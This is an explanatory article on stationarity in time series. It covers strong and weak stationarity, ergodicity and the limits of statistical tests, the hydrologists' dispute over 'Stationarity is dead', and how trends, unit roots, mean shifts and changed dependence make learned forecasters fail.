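# Non-stationarity in time series: strong stationarity, how it is violated, and why learned forecasters fail when the distribution shifts

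## Time series, windows and learned forecasters

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as the noon temperature at a weather station, a shop's daily sales or the closing price of a share. Anyone who forecasts a series from its own past assumes that the future will resemble the past in some respect. Stationarity is a strict form of that resemblance. Roughly, a series is stationary when the probabilities that govern it do not change over time, and non-stationary when they do. The idea comes from classical statistics, but it matters for machine learning because forecasting programs now learn their rules from past data, and few real series are stationary. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) lists seasonal patterns, trends, changing variance and sudden breaks as common features of real series, and gives them as a reason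 why forecasting is harder than other machine-learning tasks.

### A process and its record

Statisticians treat a recorded time series as one outcome of a stochastic process, which is a sequence of random quantities X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, one for each date, together with their joint probability distribution. This joint distribution is called the law of the process, and it covers whole histories as well as single dates. For example, it gives the probability that Monday is colder than 12 degrees, and also the probability that Monday is colder than 12 degrees and Tuesday is warmer than 15. The second probability can't be calculated from the separate probabilities for Monday and Tuesday alone.

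The laws of all finite runs of consecutive values together determine the law of the whole process, by a theorem of Kolmogorov's that appears at the start of ETH Zurich's lecture notes on time series. In principle, then, finite stretches are enough to learn a law over endless histories.

In practice, nobody can observe the law directly. A casino can roll the same die a thousand times and count the results, but a weather station records only one history. The textbook chapter *What is a time series model?* illustrates this with a plot of many possible paths, where the only one we observe is blue. Another textbook chapter, *Statistical Models*, explains that estimating a model from a single path requires assuming some regularity over time.

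### Three processes

The test cases are a few simple processes that all use random shocks, written eₜ. The shocks are independent and come from the same distribution, which has an average of zero. To make the processes easy to compare, each example assumes that yesterday's value was 18 and today's shock is +1.

In independent noise, each value is a fixed level plus an independent shock: xₜ = m + eₜ. If m is 15 and today's shock is 1, today's value is 16, and yesterday's value of 18 does not affect it. Textbooks usually call the shocks white noise, but the term is often defined more weakly. Ionides (2026), in *Modeling and Analysis of Time Series Data*, requires only that the shocks be uncorrelated, not that they be independent.

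In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a random shock, xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + eₜ. If yesterday's value was 18 and today's shock is 1, today's value is 19. The walk has no level to return to, because its position is the starting value plus the sum of all shocks so far. Share prices are the standard example. Ionides finds that daily changes in the logarithm of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, have correlations close to those of white noise, with small departures at some lags. The logarithm of the index therefore behaves much like a random walk.

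The first-order autoregression, or AR(1), lies between these two. Its formula is xₜ = m + φ(xₜ₋₁ − m) + eₜ, where the number φ (phi) sets how much of yesterday's distance from the level m carries over to today. For example, if m = 15, φ = 0.6, yesterday's value was 18 and today's noise eₜ is 1, then today's value is 15 + 0.6 × 3 + 1 = 17.8. When φ is 0, the series is independent noise around m, and when φ is 1, m cancels out and the series is a random walk.

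When φ is strictly between −1 and 1, the influence of any value on later ones fades. The correlation between values k steps apart is φ to the power k, so the speed of the fading depends on φ. The textbook chapter *Time Series Models* gives a correlation at ten steps of 0.001 for φ = 0.5 and 0.349 for φ = 0.9. A short record from an AR(1) with φ near 1 can therefore look very like a random walk, although the two behave quite differently in the long run.

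### Cutting a record into windows

A machine-learning program needs examples, each with an input and a right answer, and a time series arrives as one long string. The usual solution is to cut the string into overlapping pieces. A window is a run of consecutive values, split into a lookback, which is the input, and a horizon, which is what the forecaster must predict. ("Horizon" also means the number of values to predict.)

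A record of ten noon temperatures might be 12, 15, 14, 13, 16, 18, 17, 15, 16, 14. With a lookback of three and a horizon of one, it gives seven windows.

| Window | Lookback | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 15, 14 | 13 |
| 2 | 15, 14, 13 | 16 |
| 3 | 14, 13, 16 | 18 |
| 4 | 13, 16, 18 | 17 |
| 5 | 16, 18, 17 | 15 |
| 6 | 18, 17, 15 | 16 |
| 7 | 17, 15, 16 | 14 |

In general, a record of T values gives T − L − H + 1 windows, where L is the length of the lookback and H is the length of the horizon. The last lookback, 15, 16, 14, has no horizon yet because the values that follow it have not been observed. It is the input used to forecast them.

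Because the windows overlap, seven of them contain much less information than seven separate experiments would. The fourth temperature, 13, for example, is the answer in window 1 and part of the input in windows 2, 3 and 4. Real applications use longer windows. *Deep Frequency Derivative Learning for Non-stationary Time Series Forecasting* (Fan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) uses 96 past values to predict between 96 and 720 future ones on most datasets. Many programs also pool windows from many series. Hewamalage and colleagues call a model fitted to one series local and a model fitted across many series global, and note that even a global model forecasts each series from that series' own past values.

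### Fitting, and what the loss rewards

A learned forecaster is a function from lookback to horizon with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means choosing the parameters that minimize the average loss on past windows, where a loss function measures how bad each error is. The two most common losses are the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of (y − ŷ)² over all forecasts, and the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average of |y − ŷ|, where y is the true value and ŷ (y-hat) is the forecast.

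The ten temperatures are few enough to fit a forecaster by hand. Their average is 15. A forecaster with the same form as the AR(1) predicts 15 + φ × (last value − 15), where φ is the only parameter and the two older values in the lookback are ignored. Its mean squared error on the seven windows is (20 − 16φ + 20φ²) / 7, which is smallest at φ = 0.4, where it equals 2.4. For the lookback that ends in 14, the fitted forecast is 15 + 0.4 × (−1) = 14.6. A large neural network has millions of parameters, and training adjusts them step by step because no formula gives the best values, but it also minimises an average loss over windows.

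The loss also determines which statistic of the possible future values the forecaster learns to predict. Suppose the same lookback occurs five times in the training data, followed by 10, 10, 10, 20 and 50. The forecaster can give only one prediction for that lookback. Squared error is smallest if it predicts the mean, 20, and absolute error is smallest if it predicts the median, 10.

For any random quantity Y and any forecast c, the expected squared error equals the variance of Y plus (mean of Y − c)². Only the last term depends on c, so the mean is the best forecast. With absolute error, raising c slightly increases the error when Y is below c and reduces it by the same amount when Y is above c, so the best forecast is the median, which has half the probability on each side. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough function, squared error therefore leads to the conditional mean (the average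 of the future values given the lookback) and absolute error to the conditional median.

When the distribution of future values is skewed, its mean and median can differ greatly. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored several forecasters on them. One knew the process and forecast the true conditional mean, while another forecast 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the constant forecast had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. A forecaster that used knowledge of the process to issue the conditional median, which suits absolute error and was a little under half the mean in this example, reduced that error to 0.86. A forecaster can therefore score poorly because its training and test used different losses, even when the series has not changed.

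Squaring also gives rare large errors great weight, since an error of 10 adds a hundred times as much to the MSE as an error of 1. A brief run of very bad forecasts can dominate an MSE computed over years.

### Two naive baselines

An error of 2.4 is hard to interpret without a baseline, so forecasters commonly compare it with the errors of rules that involve little or no learning. The last-value rule repeats the most recent observation for every step of the horizon. The historical-average rule forecasts the mean of all observations so far. Nau, in *Notes on forecasting with moving averages*, describes them as the two extremes of forecasting from history, since the first uses only the latest observation and the second weights all observations equally.

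Each rule is the best forecast for one of the processes above. In a random walk, the future value is today's value plus unpredictable shocks, so the last value is the conditional mean at every horizon. In independent noise, past shocks don't help predict the next one, so the best forecast is the level m, which the historical average estimates.

The two processes also differ in how uncertain their forecasts are. For the random walk, the variance of the forecast error h steps ahead is h times the variance of one shock. Under independent noise, as *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) points out, the range of likely values is equally wide at every step. As the horizon grows, an AR(1) moves from behaving like the random walk towards behaving like independent noise. With m = 15, φ = 0.6 and a current value of 18, the best forecasts are 16.8 for the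 next step and 16.08 for the one after, and later forecasts keep falling towards 15.

On the seven temperature windows the rules score as follows.

| Forecast | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Last value (φ = 1) | 3.43 | 1.71 |
| Average of the record, 15 (φ = 0) | 2.86 | 1.43 |
| Fitted rule (φ = 0.4) | 2.40 | 1.43 |

The fitted rule beats both baselines on squared error, the loss used to choose φ, but only ties with the average on absolute error. Even the result on squared error is weak evidence, because the same seven windows were used for fitting and scoring, and the average of 15 includes temperatures that had not yet occurred when most of the forecasts were made. A fair test would be to fit the rule on earlier windows and score it on later ones.

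The last-value rule is harder to beat than it looks. Hewamalage and colleagues observe that stock prices, wind power and wind speed are all close to random walks, and that complex models of such series mostly end up following the latest value too, often with only a small percentage gain. They also warn against judging forecasts by eye. Last-value forecasts plotted one step at a time follow the true curve almost perfectly, but one step late, and readers notice the small horizontal gap between the curves instead of the vertical gap that measures the error.

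### The families of learned forecasters

Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, argue that old and new methods address the same problem of describing the distribution of future values given the past, or a feature of it such as the mean. The methods differ in which functions of the past they allow.

- A linear autoregression forecasts a constant plus a weighted sum of recent values, which Pagliaro and Anzalone (2026), in *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning*, write for p past values as c + φ₁xₜ₋₁ + … + φₚxₜ₋ₚ.
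- A decision tree sorts lookbacks into groups by yes-or-no questions ("was the last value above 16?") and forecasts the average outcome of the training windows in each group.
- A neural network passes the lookback through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights.
- A pretrained forecaster, or time-series foundation model, is a large neural network that its developers train once on many different series and then apply to new ones without further fitting.

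Pretrained forecasters grew out of global models. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes the progression from networks trained on large collections of series, to early experiments applying trained models to unseen series, to general-purpose systems such as TimeGPT. According to *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), these systems often outperform dataset-specific models.

Users care about a forecaster's loss on a future window. Kuznetsov and Mariet (2018), in *Foundations of Sequence-to-Sequence Modeling for Time Series*, define the learner's goal as a small expected loss on the next value, given everything observed so far. No forecaster can compute that expected loss, so training lowers the average loss on past windows instead, whatever the model family.

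The temperature rule shows how the substitution can fail. Suppose the ten readings came from April. On a July day at 28 degrees, the same rule forecasts 15 + 0.4 × 13 = 20.2 for the next day, because the level of 15 is built into it. The rule had the lowest squared error in April, and the April windows could not have revealed the problem. For a forecaster to learn from past windows, must the law of the whole window stay the same in future windows, or only the way the horizon depends on the lookback?

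## The definition of strong stationarity

Strong stationarity is the more demanding of these two conditions because it requires the joint distribution of all the values in a window to stay the same when the window moves in time. A process with value X(t) at date t is strongly stationary if, for every positive integer k, every set of dates t₁, …, tₖ and every shift s, the values X(t₁), …, X(tₖ) have the same joint distribution as X(t₁ + s), …, X(tₖ + s). Many textbooks call this property strict stationarity.

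With k = 1, the definition requires the chance of a noon temperature below 12 degrees to be the same on every date. With k = 2, the chance that one day is colder than 12 degrees and the next is warmer than 15 must not depend on when the two days fall, and the same applies to two days a week apart. Triples and all larger sets of days must also satisfy the condition. The temperatures can still vary widely, since only the probabilities have to stay fixed.

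The hydrologists Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, trace the formal definition to Khinchin in 1934 and quote a short version that Kolmogorov published in 1938. Machine-learning researchers use the same definition. Liu and Lehrmann (2022) state it in *DynaConF*, but argue that forecasting depends more on conditional stationarity, which means that the distribution of the next value given the lookback window does not change over time.

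### From sets of dates to training windows

A forecaster works with runs of consecutive values rather than values from arbitrary sets of dates. Ryabko (2019), in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series*, defines stationarity in terms of such runs. A series is stationary if, for every length n and start date i, the window of n values starting at date i has the same joint distribution as the window starting at date 1.

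The two definitions are equivalent. The definition for any set of dates implies the one for windows, because a window is a set of consecutive dates. For the other direction, take days 2, 5 and 9, which lie inside the window from day 2 to day 9. We can get the joint distribution of their values from that of the window by adding up the probabilities over all possible values on the other five days. If the window from day 102 to day 109 has the same joint distribution, then the values on days 102, 105 and 109 have the same joint distribution as those on days 2, 5 and 9. The same argument works for any set of dates and any shift.

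In machine learning terms, strong stationarity makes the training examples identically distributed. The seven temperature windows in the earlier table, and all future windows, are then drawn from the same distribution over four consecutive values. But the windows are not independent. Neighbouring windows overlap, and even windows further apart can be closely related, because today's weather affects next week's.

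A given forecaster also doesn't need the full definition to hold. With a lookback of 96 and a horizon of 96, each forecast and its target span 192 values, so a change that shows up only in longer windows can't affect the average loss. A related notion, n-th-order stationarity, requires the shifted joint distributions to match only for sets of up to n dates. First-order stationarity means that every value has the same distribution. Second-order stationarity also requires the joint distribution of any two values to stay the same when both dates shift by the same amount. Strong stationarity requires every order to hold. Some books, however, use "second-order stationary" for the weak stationarity described next.

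### Weak stationarity

Checking every joint probability is rarely practical, so much of classical statistics uses weak stationarity instead. A process is weakly stationary if its mean is the same at every date, its variance is finite, and the covariance of two values depends only on the time gap between them. The covariance is the average product of the two values' deviations from their means. Any strongly stationary process with finite variance is weakly stationary, as University of Maryland's *Stationary Processes* notes, because the distributions of single values and pairs determine the means and covariances.

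A weakly stationary process need not be strongly stationary. A standard counterexample appears in UC Santa Cruz's *Homework 1* (2017) and, in a slightly different form, in a collection of solved exercises from Charles University (2021). Let U be uniform between 0 and 2π, and let X(t) = cos(tU) for t = 1, 2, 3, … As U runs from 0 to 2π, the angle tU goes around the circle t times at constant speed, so it is equally likely to point in any direction. Every X(t) therefore has the same distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1/2. For two different times s and t, the product cos(sU)cos(tU) equals ½[cos((t − s)U) + cos((t + s)U)], and both terms average to zero, so the values are uncorrelated and the process is weakly stationary. It is also white noise in the weaker sense that Ionides uses.

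But it is not strongly stationary, because the joint distribution of X(1) and X(2) differs from that of X(2) and X(3). The double-angle formula gives X(2) = 2X(1)² − 1, so if X(1) is 0, then X(2) must be −1. If X(2) is 0, however, X(3) can be about 0.71 or −0.71, with equal probability. The mean of X(1)²X(2) is also 1/4, while the mean of X(2)²X(3) is 0.

A forecaster trained on many draws of the first pair would learn the rule 2x² − 1 and make no errors. On the second pair, the same rule has a mean squared error of 1, compared with 0.5 for a constant forecast of 0. Checking means, variances and correlations would not have revealed the difference between the pairs.

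In a less exotic example, only the shape of the distribution changes. Suppose all values are independent. On odd dates they are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and on even dates they are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The means, variances and covariances never change, so the process is weakly stationary. But about 4.6% of values on odd dates lie more than 2 away from zero, and none do on even dates, which matters when forecasting the risk of extreme values.

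A process can also be strongly stationary without being weakly stationary. Independent draws from any one distribution satisfy the strong definition. The Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + x²)), has such heavy tails that its mean and variance don't exist, so independent Cauchy values fail the weak definition. The average of a thousand Cauchy values has the same distribution as one value, so the historical-average rule never improves as the record grows, and every forecast has an infinite expected squared error.

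For Gaussian processes, weak and strong stationarity are equivalent. Every finite set of values from a Gaussian process has a joint normal distribution, and the means, variances and covariances completely determine that distribution. If they don't change under a time shift, the joint distributions don't change either. A bell-shaped histogram of single values isn't enough to show that a process is Gaussian, because the joint distributions must also be normal.

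### When is an AR(1) stationary?

Whether an AR(1) process is stationary depends on both φ and how the first value arises. The formula xₜ = m + φ(xₜ₋₁ − m) + eₜ describes how each value follows from the one before, but doesn't specify how the first value arises. Textbooks often omit this condition and call the AR(1) stationary whenever φ lies strictly between −1 and 1.

Suppose the shocks are normal with mean 0 and variance σ². Today's shock is independent of yesterday's value, so

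variance today = φ² × variance yesterday + σ².

In a stationary process the two variances must be equal. If both are v, then v = φ²v + σ², so v = σ²/(1 − φ²). The mean must also stay constant, so μ = m + φ(μ − m), which gives μ = m. With m = 15, φ = 0.6 and σ² = 1, the first value must have mean 15 and variance 1/0.64 = 1.5625, or a standard deviation of 1.25.

If the first value is normal with this mean and variance, the second is a sum of independent normal quantities, so it is normal with the same mean and variance, and so are all later values. A window at any date therefore starts with a draw from the same normal distribution, and each later value in it comes from the previous one by the same formula with a new shock. Windows of the same length thus have the same joint distribution at every date, so the process is strongly stationary.

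Now let the same process start at exactly 18.

| Steps after the start | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 1 | 16.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 16.08 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 15.65 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 15.02 | 1.56 |

The distribution changes at every step, so the process is not stationary, but after ten steps the difference hardly matters. This happens from any start, because after k steps the value equals m + φᵏ(first value − m) plus a weighted sum of shocks. The middle term shrinks to zero, and the distribution of the rest approaches the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Only this starting distribution can make the process stationary. In a stationary process, the first value has the same distribution as the value k steps later, for every k. Since those later distributions converge to the normal distribution above, the first value must already have that distribution.

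People who simulate such processes usually throw away the first few hundred values for this reason. But the formula that links each value to the next is the same throughout, so a forecaster that had learned it from the later values would forecast the early ones just as well.

When φ is 1, the equation becomes v = v + σ², which no finite variance satisfies, so no starting distribution makes the random walk stationary.

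### Ergodicity

A stable distribution helps a forecaster only if the forecaster can learn it, and a single record may not be enough, however long it is. For example, let Y be a random variable, and let X(t) = Y for every t. Shifting the times doesn't change the joint distributions, so the process is strongly stationary. But each record repeats one draw of Y, so a longer record gives no more information about the distribution of Y. If that draw is 7, the record's average is 7, even if the mean of Y is 0.

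A process is ergodic when this can't happen. Ryabko's definition uses events about a finite run of values, such as "two consecutive days at 15 degrees or more", which occurs in four of the nine consecutive pairs in the ten temperatures. The process is ergodic if, for every such event, its frequency along the record converges with probability 1 to a constant that is the same for all records. If the process is also stationary, the constant is the event's true probability, by the ergodic theorem. A single endless record is then enough to learn the probability of every such event. Independent Cauchy values are ergodic even though their average never settles. For example, the share of values below 1 converges to the correct probability of 3/4.

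A sinusoid with a random phase is a subtler case. Let X(t) = cos(2πt/P + Θ), where t counts time steps, P is the period, and the phase Θ is uniform between 0 and 2π. A shift in time only adds a constant to the phase, and a uniform angle plus a constant is still uniform, so the process is strongly stationary even though every record is periodic. When P = 4 and Θ = 0, the record repeats the values 0, −1, 0, 1. When P = 4 and Θ = π/4, every value is 0.71 or −0.71. Both records have the same mean, 0, and the same mean square, 1/2, as the process. But a quarter of the values in the first record exceed 0.9, and none in the second do, so the process is not ergodic. If P is irrational, the values in each record are spread evenly over the cycle in the long run, and the process is ergodic.

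The process is stationary only because its phase Θ is random. If we know that Θ is 0, then X(4) is always 1 and X(5) is always 0, so the distribution depends on t. Seasonal series are non-stationary for the same reason, because we know which month it is.

These failures of ergodicity have a common form. By the ergodic decomposition theorem, every stationary process is a mixture of stationary ergodic ones. Valadier's *What Differentiates Stationary Stochastic Processes from Ergodic Ones* traces the theorem back to von Neumann. A stationary process can therefore be pictured as drawing one ergodic process at random and running it forever. In the constant example, the draw sets the value of Y, and the process then repeats it. Ryabko concludes that anyone observing a stationary process is observing an ergodic one, so the two can be treated alike for most practical purposes. That is reasonable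 for a forecaster of one series, since all its data come from the process that was drawn. It is less reassuring for a forecaster that must work on a new series, because the new series comes from another draw and may follow a different process.

A process can also be ergodic without being stationary. Ryabko's example is a Markov chain that starts away from its long-run distribution. A Markov chain jumps between a few states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The AR(1) that starts at 18 behaves the same way, and its long-run average is 15. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari write instead that ergodicity cannot hold for a non-stationary process, and that this rules out inference from data. Part of the conflict is over definitions, because they require time averages to equal the expected value, and a non-stationary process may not have a single expected value. Their warning is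 right for a series with a lasting trend, whose average describes no particular date, but the AR(1) shows that it is too strong as a general rule.

### One record, many laws

Strong stationarity is a property of a process's probability law, although data sets are often called stationary or non-stationary. The same record can come from a stationary or a non-stationary process.

The ten temperatures, for example, could come from a process that repeats them forever in order, starting at a point in the cycle chosen uniformly at random. This process is strongly stationary, and it produces exactly the record we saw with probability 1/10. The temperatures could also come from a process that produces those ten values on those ten dates with certainty. That process is not stationary, because its mean is 12 on the first day and 15 on the second. The same construction works for any finite record, including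 one that climbs steadily for a century.

For this reason, no test can decide between stationarity and everything else. Ryabko points out that, for any assumption, "anything else" always includes a distribution concentrated on exactly the observed data. A test therefore needs a restricted alternative, and that restriction is an assumption that must also be justified.

If we assume only stationarity and ergodicity, we can answer some questions but not other, very similar ones.

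Whether the law itself can be estimated depends on how we measure the distance between processes. Ryabko compares the probabilities of all finite patterns, with less weight on longer ones. Replacing the probabilities with observed frequencies gives an estimate that converges to the true distance for every stationary ergodic process. *Statistical inference for dynamical systems* (2012) reports a theorem of Ornstein and Weiss that no procedure is consistent for all such processes under the stricter d-bar distance, which measures how often two processes must disagree when we pair them up as closely as possible.

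Although the frequencies converge, they may do so arbitrarily slowly. Without further assumptions, no length of record guarantees a bound on the error.

Slow convergence also makes it impossible to determine whether two records come from the same process. Ryabko (2008), in *An impossibility result for process discrimination*, proved that every test gives wrong answers for some stationary ergodic processes, however long the records are. The proof constructs such a process for any given test.

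1. Start with a process that only produces 1s. Given two records of it, the test must eventually answer "same" with high probability.
2. Alter the process in states that it can't reach before that moment, so that a hidden switch determines whether it produces 0s or 1s there. Two runs with opposite switch positions look like two different processes, and the test must eventually answer "different".
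3. In states further out still, let the switch reset at random. Over a longer time the two runs now follow the same law, so the test must go back to "same".
4. Repeat without end.

The result is one stationary ergodic process, and when the test receives two independent records of it, its answers never settle down.

To detect a distribution shift, someone who runs a forecaster has to decide whether the records before and after some date come from the same process. Ryabko's book shows that this problem has no solution in general, so we can't tell whether a difference between the records is real or just a long fluctuation. If we already know that exactly one change occurred, though, we can locate it by choosing the date that maximises the estimated distance between the two parts. We can also tell which of two records a third one resembles more.

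Practical tests for change avoid the theorem by making stronger assumptions, for example that values are independent or that dependence fades at a known rate. Ryabko notes that correct tests exist for independent data and for many parametric families. The results of such tests are reliable only to the extent that their assumptions hold.

A fixed lookback of r values contains all the useful information if the process is Markov of order r, meaning that the next value depends only on the last r. Morvai and Weiss (2005), in *On Classifying Processes*, proved that no rule can decide whether a stationary ergodic process of 0s and 1s is Markov of some finite order, even if the probability of a correct answer only has to approach 1 as the record grows. They point out that for any such process and any window length N, some Markov chain of order at most N gives all windows of length N exactly the same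 law. They also construct a process that isn't Markov of any finite order but whose windows of length N have almost the same law. A finite record gives little information beyond short windows, so it can't distinguish the two. By alternating between the two constructions, Morvai and Weiss obtain one process on which any supposed rule's answer keeps changing.

Morvai and Weiss cite a 1998 theorem by Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz that no method's error in estimating the probability of the next value is sure to shrink to zero as the record grows, even for a fairly simple class of stationary ergodic processes. A scheme Morvai published in 2003 succeeds for all stationary ergodic processes of 0s and 1s, but only at times the scheme selects, and the gaps between those times grow very quickly.

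Ryabko conjectured that any test whose probability of error shrinks to zero can be replaced by one that eventually stops making errors. *Weak but Not Strong Asymptotic Testability* (2026) gives a counterexample. For some questions, even the best available test will never stop making occasional errors, though they become increasingly rare.

These theorems show that statistical tests alone cannot certify that a process is stationary. The rest of the case has to come from knowledge of what produced the data. The theorems don't imply that statistics is useless in practice, because they concern the worst process in a very large class, and a temperature series is unlikely to be such a worst case.

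### The hydrologists' dispute

Water engineers have argued publicly about stationarity for years, because they use past river flows to decide how high to build a dam or how wide to make a drain. *Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008) describes stationarity as the idea that natural systems fluctuate "within an unchanging envelope of variability". In practice, this meant that a quantity such as the annual flood peak had a probability distribution that was fixed or repeated every year, and that engineers could estimate it from the instrument record. Allowing a yearly cycle makes this definition looser than strong stationarity. The paper argues that, given the scale of climate change, water planners should no longer assume stationarity by default.

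Koutsoyiannis and Montanari replied that the slogan wrongly equates non-stationarity with change. Everything in nature changes, they write, and stationary processes exist to describe change. Only models have probability laws, so the terms "stationary" and "non-stationary" apply to models, not to rivers. In a non-stationary model, some feature of the law must be a deterministic function of time. To justify such a model, a modeller should derive that function by reasoning rather than infer it from the data, and then check it against data not used to build the model.

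Their main illustration is an artificial series of 1,000 values, of which the first 150 are the known past. The past contains two clear steps, a large rise at about time 70 and a smaller fall at about time 120. A single stationary process generated the whole series, although common practice would be to fit a different law to each of the three periods separated by these steps. After time 150, the local average keeps changing in ways that nobody could have foreseen at that point. They recommend forecasting with the overall mean and the full variance for a long horizon, and with the current local average and a smaller variance for a short one.

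They also think the mistake is dangerous. A non-stationary model explains part of the variation as a known trend and leaves less to chance, so it understates the risk if the trend is not real. They do accept non-stationary models where planners can predict the change, as with a new dam or a growing city.

Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'*, adopt the formal definition in terms of joint distributions. They write a river's flow as Z = a + bz, where a and b are functions of time that human activity may drive, and z is a stationary random process. Z can be non-stationary because a and b can change over time, but stationary statistics remain useful for z.

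They concede that the observed flows rarely give grounds to reject stationarity if we allow for dependence over long periods. They argue from physics instead. Warmer air holds more water, and warming affects rainfall, snow and evaporation, so the water cycle must be changing even if noise still hides the change. They worry more about missing a real trend than about seeing a false one, because dams and drains last for decades while the effect grows. They accept Montanari and Koutsoyiannis's (2014) point that a non-stationary model has more parameters, which makes its estimates less certain, but they do not think this is a reason to leave climate change out.

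Despite their opposing titles, both sides accept that steps and trends in a record don't prove non-stationarity. The remaining question is how to handle a change that is probably real but hard to predict. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would treat it as random, keep a stationary model and widen the uncertainty. This works if the unpredictable changes are themselves stationary, like the wandering average in their example. It is harder to defend for greenhouse warming, which Milly and colleagues describe as a unique event with no equally rapid precedent in the geological record. They also correctly point out that if the uncertainty is wider in future than it was in the past, the variance has changed over time and the model is no longer stationary by anyone's definition. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari are right, though, that a trend line through 150 observations is poor evidence about the next 850.

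American practice is moving away from the stationary assumption. Engineers will use Atlas 15, a new rainfall atlas from the weather and ocean agency NOAA, to design infrastructure. NOAA describes it as a shift to non-stationary estimates of extreme rain. A pilot for Montana had one volume based on historical data and observed trends and another based on climate-model projections. According to Smith (2025), the plan for the full release was a single volume of present-day estimates, based on historical data and a non-stationary method. If the trends in that volume come mainly from the rainfall record, they will rely on a kind of evidence that both sides of the dispute consider weak.

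## How a series comes to violate stationarity

The hydrologists argued mainly about trends, but a series can violate stationarity in other ways, some of which harm forecasts much more than a steady trend does. Six kinds of violation cover most real cases. In the equations below, eₜ is again an independent shock with mean zero and the same distribution at every date.

### Trends, seasons and changing variance

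A deterministic trend adds a fixed function of the date to the series. The simplest is a straight line, which gives xₜ = a + bt + eₜ. Water use roughly follows this pattern in a city that gains the same number of households every year. The trend breaks the definition at k = 1, because the mean, a + bt, differs on every date. The deviations from the trend line, eₜ, are still stationary, so statisticians call such a series trend-stationary.

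Seasonality with a fixed calendar phase has the form xₜ = m + A cos(2πt/365 + θ) + eₜ for daily data, where A is the size of the yearly swing and θ is a known number. In temperatures, the Earth's tilt causes this swing as the planet orbits the sun. Such a series also violates stationarity at k = 1, since noon temperatures in July and December have different distributions, but only for some shifts. A shift of exactly 365 days leaves the distribution unchanged. Daily temperatures can therefore be treated as 365 interleaved stationary series, one for each day of the year, each of which gains one value a year.

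A series with changing variance has the form xₜ = m + σₜeₜ, where the shocks eₜ have variance 1 and σₜ depends on the date. The mean stays at m, but the distribution around it widens and narrows, so the series also violates stationarity at k = 1. Commodity markets, for example, have calm and turbulent periods. Pasula (2023), in *Real World Time Series Benchmark Datasets with Distribution Shifts*, converted 30 years of prices for three crude oils into percentage changes and sorted the dates into three regimes, which line up partly with recessions. Under squared error, the best point forecast is still m in every period. But its errors grow in turbulent periods, and a range of likely values estimated in calm periods will then be too narrow.

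### Unit roots

The random walk, xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + eₜ, violates stationarity because its variance grows over time. If the walk starts at 0, as in the textbook chapter *Nonstationarity I*, the variances of the shocks add up, so xₜ has variance tσ², where σ² is the variance of one shock. If σ is 1, the standard deviation is 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000, which is why a walk keeps leaving its past range. The expected value is 0 at every date, so checking only the mean would miss the violation.

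A series with a unit root is non-stationary because shocks to it last. News that makes a company more valuable raises its share price, and nothing later pulls the price back to its old level. Economists call the result a stochastic trend, since the series makes long movements up and down but chance determines their direction. For an autoregression with one lag and coefficient φ, the name "unit root" comes from the polynomial 1 − φz, whose root, z = 1/φ, equals 1 when φ does. Autoregressions with more lags have longer polynomials, and a root of 1 has the same effect.

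Unit roots also interfere with fitting. If we fit an AR(1) by least squares to T values of a random walk, the estimate of φ is too low. According to *Nonstationarity I*, it averages about 1 − 5.3/T, or 0.947 for 100 values. The fitted rule then pulls its forecasts towards a level the series doesn't have, and does worse than repeating the last value.

Two unrelated series with stochastic trends can also appear closely related. In the chapter's regression of the American unemployment rate on the logarithm of Japanese industrial production, the coefficient is 2.22 for 1962 to 1985 and −7.78 for 1986 to 2012, and each looks highly significant by the usual standards. A forecaster that takes other series as inputs can learn such a relationship in training, and the relationship can then reverse when the forecaster is in use.

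### Mean shifts

In a mean shift, the level that the series varies around jumps at some date. The simplest version is xₜ = m + eₜ before the date and xₜ = m + Δ + eₜ from then on. A weather station produces one when it installs a new thermometer that reads 3 degrees too high. The definition fails at k = 1, but only for dates on opposite sides of the jump, and the series is stationary within each side. After the jump, the forecasts of a model that has learned the old level will still be biased towards that level.

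### Changed dependence

All the violations so far alter the distribution of single values. A change in how values depend on each other need not.

If an AR(1) series, xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + eₜ, has mean 0, variance 1 and normal shocks, the shocks must have variance 1 − φ², which is 0.19 when φ = 0.9. If φ then switches to −0.9 and the shocks keep the same distribution, the variance of the next value is (−0.9)² × 1 + 0.19 = 1, as before. Every value before and after the switch therefore has the same normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A histogram would show no change, and no value need fall outside the training range. The definition first fails at k = 2, because the correlation between neighbouring values changes from 0.9 to −0.9.

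A forecaster trained before the switch has learned to multiply the last value by 0.9. Before the switch, its error is just the shock, so its MSE is 0.19. Afterwards, if the last value is x, the next value is −0.9x + e and the forecast is 0.9x. The error is therefore e − 1.8x, and the MSE is 0.19 + 1.8² = 3.43. This is 18 times the forecaster's earlier MSE and more than three times the MSE of ignoring the data and always predicting zero, which is 1 both before and after the switch.

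A smaller drop in φ also makes the old rule less accurate. If φ falls from 0.9 to φ′ and the variance stays at 1, the rule's MSE is 1.81 − 1.8φ′. This reaches 1 when φ′ is 0.45, so once φ has halved, the rule is no better than predicting the mean. Forecasts two steps ahead are unaffected even if φ changes from 0.9 to −0.9. The correlation at two steps is φ², which remains 0.81, so multiplying the last value by 0.81 is still the best rule.

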